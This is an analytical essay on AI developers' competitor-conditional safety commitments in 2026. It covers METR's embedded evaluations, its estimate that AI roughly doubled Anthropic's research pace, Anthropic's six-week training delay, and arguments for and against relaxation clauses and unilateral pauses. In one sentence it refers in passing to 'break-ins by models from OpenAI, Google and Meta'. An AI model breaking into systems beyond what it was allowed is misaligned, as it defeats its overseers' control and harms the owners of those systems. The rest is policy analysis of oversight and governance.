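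OpenAI then made the same commitment, although its Preparedness Framework did not require it to match a competitor's better practice. Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman wrote that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before giving the public more assurance. He said OpenAI was "excited by ideas like independent auditors". Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several companies signed later that month, advocated similar steps across the industry.

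This fits what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices. He says recruitment is one cause. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in it. Thezvi likes this effect but worries that applicants may name such practices mainly to please Anthropic, which would mislead its competitors about how much the practices matter to applicants. Access for outside evaluators was also easy to match, because a company that admits a few outsiders bears some expense and risks leaks but can keep training its models at full speed.

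In thezvi's view, both companies have carried out the promise only in part. Anthropic let in six METR employees in October. The pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring took place before OpenAI made its promise, so it was not a result of the exchange. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its employees had already spent three weeks on a similar test at Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities.

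METR's list of updates from October 2025 to early November 2026 includes seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and systems, and three of OpenAI's. These counts are a rough measure of openness, because one deep review can reveal more than several shallow ones and the list covers only METR's work.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR conducted a separate study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, which began before the commitment to embedded evaluators. It examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The main conclusion of its report, published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

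The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, which allows for other uncertainties, ranges from 1.3 to 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which appeared to be happening by October.

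Estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had risen through the autumn. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

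Those unreleased models matter because someone who looked only at public models could still argue, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate. A competitor could have missed the acceleration if it relied on Anthropic's releases to judge whether the company had a highly capable model.

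METR also gave reasons for doubt. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report that the gains may be confined to tasks that a computer can grade and not extend to "messy" ones that are hard to define. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. METR's staff disagreed among themselves about parts of the evidence. On the other hand, further automation could speed up progress even more than METR expects.

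Anthropic's employees gave a far higher figure in informal polls on Slack, estimating that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and individual productivity does not translate directly into faster progress for a company. For example, if coding takes 30 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.4 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3/12)).

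Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's judgement about one of the facts that determine whether Anthropic has to delay.

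### Whether Anthropic has promised to delay now

Anthropic's promise to delay while it is in the lead applies only if it has a highly capable model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. METR's finding is relevant to the first condition.

The threshold for automated AI research is reached if Anthropic's models can replace its whole research staff, or if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress. In October, the models still worked mostly as assistants and could not replace the staff, so only the second condition could apply.

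METR's results point to automation as the main cause, as the policy requires. Progress could also accelerate further, since METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. The size of the acceleration is less certain, because the estimate of 1.9 is just short of double and its confidence interval includes values on both sides of 2.

Version 3.4 of the policy requires progress to be twice as fast as both baselines, but METR's figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with an earlier period, not with the rate that Anthropic would expect now without significant help from AI.

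METR's figures allow a rough estimate of that second comparison. If the old rate is 1, the new rate is 1.9, and AI caused 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, then AI contributed 0.72. Without that contribution the rate would be 1.18, so progress would be about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been (1.9 ÷ 1.18). For this ratio to reach 2, with AI still causing 80 per cent of the increase, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast as in the earlier period, which is near the top of METR's interval. But AI already helped somewhat in the earlier period, so the true rate without AI is probably lower than this estimate, and AI's effect is probably larger.

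Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, "the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". In August, Anthropic had concluded the opposite about its progress up to that point. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* notes that the August Risk Report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, but Anthropic found that this growth did not meet its definition of a doubling.

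Five days after METR published its report, Anthropic declared in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold, although it had just assessed Mythos 5.2 as below that threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic rely on a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic did not appear to have published that report by early December, although Amodei's essay covered some of the new safety measures that McCandlish had also promised.

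The first condition for the promise may therefore hold even though Anthropic has not named a highly capable model. The condition requires only that the company will have one "very soon", and Anthropic has said it expects to build models that justify its determination, though how soon is unclear.

The second condition probably does not hold. Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but METR's study covered only Anthropic. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it could double its rate of progress well before then, as Anthropic may have done with models that only assist people. OpenAI also has internal models that Anthropic cannot examine, so Anthropic could be well ahead and still lack the evidence its promise requires.

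Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is also unlikely to apply. After the break-ins by models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, Anthropic would have trouble finding strong evidence that every close competitor could make a convincing safety case.

The delay of November 2026 also differs from the promise to delay while ahead. The promise would require a strong argument that Anthropic has contained catastrophic risk, whereas Amodei tied the start of pretraining to whether Anthropic is satisfied with its progress in January. He did not define that standard, and the company could meet it without making such an argument.

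## Whether the clauses empty the commitments or describe them honestly

In November 2026, Anthropic held back its next model in a close race, though its policy doesn't promise to delay in that situation. People who distrust competitor-conditional clauses can cite this as evidence that the clauses have little to do with what a company does, while defenders can answer that a company doesn't need a rigid promise to act responsibly. The two sides have been arguing since OpenAI published its relaxation clause in April 2025, and the argument was renewed when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

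### What the critics argue

Critics say that these clauses release a company from its promise just when it would gain by breaking it, which is when the promise matters most. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, who took the relaxation clause as a sign that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governs its decisions.

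This objection applies more to Anthropic's policy than to OpenAI's. Competition alone does not release OpenAI from its commitments. If a well-protected rival model is about to reach the market first, OpenAI must still finish its own safeguards before it releases. Anthropic's promise to delay while it is ahead ends when a rival gets close. Its promise to match careful competitors then applies only if all the close competitors are careful. Still, a promise that holds only in easy conditions has some use, because companies neglect safeguards out of haste or disorganization as well as competitive pressure.

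Critics also expect that some competitor will nearly always meet the condition. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months and have hardly any working safeguards. If this continues, OpenAI could point to a competitor with weak safeguards about half a year after a closed model first reaches a given level of cyber ability. Defenders can reply that OpenAI's filters would by then prevent less misuse, and that the company would still have to show that relaxing them added little risk. That reply is fair for misuse, but the availability of an open-weight model is no reason for OpenAI to monitor its own systems less closely.

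A third complaint is that each company decides for itself when its commitments apply. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that "voluntary commitments only go so far". She criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations. The day before, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Companies also have money at stake in these decisions. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped its promise to pause, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*.

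An unconditional promise has the same defect, though there the company judges only its own model.

Finally, critics fear that a company that announces an exception leads others to expect carelessness. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, responded to OpenAI's 2025 framework by saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". In that response he was describing companies racing towards artificial general intelligence, and he didn't explain how the clause would speed them up. The most likely way is imitation. GovAI similarly worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

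Readers may also think an exception is broader than it is. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework does not clearly allow that. A rival that learned of the policy from the press might expect OpenAI to act more recklessly than the framework allows.

There is little sign so far that OpenAI copied Anthropic's retreat. Constantin reported that OpenAI announced stricter measures in August 2026, but the announcement followed a security failure at OpenAI, so it is weak evidence about how companies respond to each other's policies.

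Chris Painter, the director of METR, told TIME that he liked Anthropic's new emphasis on transparent risk reporting, but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without firm lines accepts a little more danger each time. This can happen without bad faith, because each decision can look reasonable next to the previous one. Outsiders could notice the drift in the Risk Reports, but only if they compare each report with the early ones as well as the latest. Painter also thought the change showed Anthropic moving into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, which would make the policy an accurate description of an alarming situation.

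### What the defenders answer

Defenders of the clauses begin with the collective-action problem. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training models. He did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. In June 2026, Quartz reported Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads the field but would not start the wider deliberation that is needed.

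OpenAI gives different reasons. In 2025 it argued that a competitor's unprotected system makes OpenAI's own safeguards less effective. That argument is about wasted effort and does not depend on who is ahead. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also argued in November 2026 that commercial competition gives users more choice and limits the concentration of power. That is a reason to want several strong developers, but not a reason for any particular one to keep its position.

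Defenders also argue that a company under enough pressure would amend an unconditional promise anyway. Anthropic's history supports this, since the company removed its promise to pause before ever having to act on it. GovAI was less troubled by the loss than other critics, partly because it already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Critics can reply that a company's unwillingness to keep a promise is its own choice rather than an outside fact, and that making the promise made breaking it more harmful to the company. GovAI also accepts this. It writes that a company that broke its pause commitment by deploying a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators, and that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk will not cause the same reaction. A promise that a company would probably break can therefore still do some good, because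 breaking it would draw attention.

From this follows the argument about honesty. GovAI's first reaction to the 2026 policy was negative, but on a closer reading it concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't follow. It compared three courses that Anthropic could have taken:

- It could have kept the promise and actually paused, and fallen behind.
- It could have kept the promise and used its old footnote about careless competitors to go ahead anyway.
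- It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures. GovAI preferred this course.

GovAI objected that the second course would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. OpenAI's clause creates the same temptation. GovAI's assessment therefore supports Anthropic's decision to state its limits openly, but is an argument against relaxation clauses.

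Whether the change was honest also depends on what Anthropic had led people to believe. A board member described the old approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", after Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Anthropic, however, could always amend its policy. GovAI notes that many people nevertheless took the pause commitment to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of them have since lost trust in the company's other commitments, and they took its candour in 2026 as an admission that the pause commitment had not been binding for the previous two and a half years.

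The clauses have not described the companies' conduct very accurately either, since in 2026 both companies showed more restraint than their clauses required. A clause can honestly state what a company reserves the right to do without accurately predicting what it will do.

The defenders' last argument is that strict triggers distort capability testing. GovAI reports that this was one of Anthropic's two justifications for changing its policy, along with the collective-action problem. Under the old policy, a company that declared a high threshold crossed would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new policy, explained the reasoning in more detail. Dangerous-capability tests often give unclear results, so a company that wants to avoid declaring a threshold crossed can ask for another test without having to lie.

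The record is mixed. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts that in May 2025, Anthropic applied a new level of protection, ASL-3, to Claude 4 Opus after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. The old policy did not prevent that decision. But Anthropic could meet the ASL-3 requirements without stopping work, and the temptation to avoid declaring a threshold met should be strongest where it could not. Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met in November 2026, when doing so no longer committed it to a general pause. That fits the defenders' theory, though one case can't show what Anthropic would have done under the old rules.

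Competitor-conditional clauses don't remove the temptation, since they give a company similar reasons to misjudge its competitors.

### Whether pausing alone makes the world less safe

Much of the defence rests on the claim that a responsible developer would make matters worse by pausing while others continued. That claim has four premises:

- Competitors really are less careful.
- The pause would cost the developer its lead.
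- A lead in careful hands buys safety.
- A developer keeps its influence over others only while it is at the frontier.

Some developers plainly do less than Anthropic or OpenAI, and three of the nine companies in the 2026 AI Safety Index received an F. But a developer that pauses lets its nearest competitor take the lead, and that competitor may not be the most careless one. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI overtook it, the new leader would be a company that had stopped training its best models in September. The July petition for tools to slow AI development offers a little evidence that attitudes differ between companies, though worried staff don't guarantee careful practice. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes figures showing that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind division.

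A company's caution also depends on how it acts, so the company can lose it. A cautious developer that matches a reckless rival's speed to keep the rival from leading may end up taking similar risks. If it does, it can no longer justify its speed by being the safer of the two.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called his company's six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone, but a short pause would not by itself cause that.

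The delay may hurt Anthropic less than its length suggests. The company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, so investors were apparently not alarmed. Thezvi argues that laboratories invest so little in safety that moving resources into it would serve their own interests, because more people would then buy and use their products.

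The answer depends on how long the pause would last. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause until its safeguards were adequate, however long that took. For its most dangerous future models, this might have meant protecting the weights from the best-equipped state attackers. GovAI reports that Karnofsky writes that the highest level of security on RAND's scale isn't currently possible. A company that waited for it would lose any lead it had. The premise is therefore a strong argument against an open-ended pause, but a much weaker one against a pause of six weeks or three months, which a company could promise and still compete.

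Anthropic says it would lose the ability to do safety research if it fell behind. The best models do help with this research. One commentator whom thezvi quotes was "shocked" by how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and thought an extra six months might now decide the outcome. His remark supports having access to strong models, but it also supports slowing down once a company has them.

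A lead reduces risk only if the company gives up some of it. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. The November delay is an example of giving up part of a lead. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following them. LinkedIn showed about 5,570 Anthropic employees in July, so the move involved a few per cent of the staff, though presumably a larger share of the technical staff.

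Amodei thinks that the leading company can do more to pull others towards good practice than one that is behind. The leader may also be the most credible party to propose a slowdown, since nobody can accuse it of trying to stop a race that it is losing. But InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, argued that the leaders' calls for safety could help them keep their advantage by letting them write the rules for everyone.

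Amodei adds in a footnote that a company that is not ahead can still lead by example, though less powerfully. METR has influenced nearly every leading developer without training a frontier model. A pause might also persuade people by itself. GovAI thinks it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have encouraged action on the collective-action problem. Governments might equally have thought the company deluded, and nobody has tried a pause on a large enough scale to find out.

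The argument holds only if the first two premises and at least one of the other two are true. Someone who thought each premise 75 per cent likely, and treated them as independent, would give the argument about a 53 per cent chance of holding (0.75 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.25²)). The premises are not independent, but the example shows how someone could find each one plausible and still be nearly undecided about the conclusion.

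The argument also compares pausing alone only with carrying on, and leaves out a joint pause. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on a safety framework for several weeks, though he gave no details. Lawyers have warned that such coordination might break American competition law by restricting output. Amodei has proposed an exemption, which Lehane thinks is unnecessary. If a few leading companies could lawfully agree to the same pause, each would lose less by pausing, and the case against pausing alone would not apply. Such an agreement would not fully meet Anthropic's standard, since the company told Quartz that a credible slowdown needs well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped.

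### Three designs on the same facts

Suppose a developer finishes a model that crosses its threshold for cyberattack capability. The developer needs one more month to secure the weights and three months to build good filters against misuse. A competitor already sells access to an equally capable model with no filters. The developer could have written its framework in any of three ways.

| | Unconditional promise, amendable at will | Relaxation clause with conditions | Fixed base with conditional additions |
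|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must do | Wait three months, or amend the promise first | Wait three months, unless it confirms the competitor's failings and finds little added risk; it may then release with weaker filters | Secure the weights, which takes one month; add the filters only if competitors have them |
| What outsiders learn | That the text has changed, and any reason the company gives | That the company is relaxing its safeguards, and perhaps how they compare with the competitor's | Which safeguards the company will keep in every case, and what would make it add more |
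| What a breach looks like | A release without the filters while the old text is in force | No announcement, weaker protection than the competitor's, or a careless assessment | A release before the weights are secure |

The first design sets the highest standard, but the company can abandon all of it in a day. If it amends the promise before releasing the model, it has not breached anything. Outsiders will see the change, which may embarrass the company.

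A relaxation clause requires the developer to give a reason that others can examine. The developer would probably release after about a month too, because a competitor that sells only access gives it no good excuse for weak weight security. An outsider could see that the developer had made no announcement, but the most important breach, failing to confirm the facts "rigorously", would be the hardest to prove.

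A fixed base is easier to audit because an inspector with access to the company can check whether the weights are secure without knowing anything about the competitor. It resembles the European Union's two-part target for 2020. But a developer can choose a base it would meet anyway, and can amend it like any other voluntary promise.

Suppose the competitor adds excellent filters before the developer releases. Nothing changes for a developer that made the unconditional promise. A developer with a relaxation clause can no longer use it and must finish its full safeguards. A developer with a fixed base must add the filters it had left out. All three must wait the full three months, so the designs differ mainly in what they permit while a competitor is careless and in how easily outsiders can detect a breach.

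Anthropic's present policy is closest to the fixed base. GovAI lists the ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons among the commitments that hold regardless of competitors, and notes that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards when it rewrote the policy. But GovAI also finds it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet even these commitments. GovAI suggests additions to the base that would burden the company relatively little and require no knowledge of competitors, such as minimum staffing or spending for the safety goals in the Roadmap, or board approval before the company deploys a model above a certain capability level.

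### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree partly about facts that evidence could settle: whether Anthropic would ever have kept its promise to pause, whether other companies copy a weaker policy, and whether governments would respond to a lone pause with alarm or indifference. In late 2026, a leading developer showed that it would accept a delay of at least six weeks. This bears on the first question and makes Kaplan's remark that stopping would help nobody look too sweeping, but no developer has yet shown that it would accept a delay without a foreseeable end.

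They also disagree about what a commitment is, and more evidence about AI would not settle that. The critics think a company that makes a commitment gives up an option so that others can rely on its promise. A researcher might take a job because of the promise, or a legislator might decide that a law can wait. On this view, Anthropic broke its word in February 2026, even though it followed its own rules for amendments.

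Many defenders treat a safety framework more like a public plan, which is useful if it gets employees to do difficult work they would otherwise put off. Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as "ambitious but achievable" and says falling short of them would reflect poorly on the company. A company should correct a plan that turns out to be unrealistic, because keeping an impossible one only teaches its staff to ignore it.

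A company can reasonably hold the second view, but then it can't also ask employees, customers or governments to rely on the text as they would on a promise. Bogen, arguing from the critics' side, reached much the same conclusion about voluntary commitments, and Amodei now writes that only law can ensure widespread compliance. GovAI adds that a company that blames a collective action problem for its weaker promises should push harder for regulation than Anthropic had by the spring of 2026.
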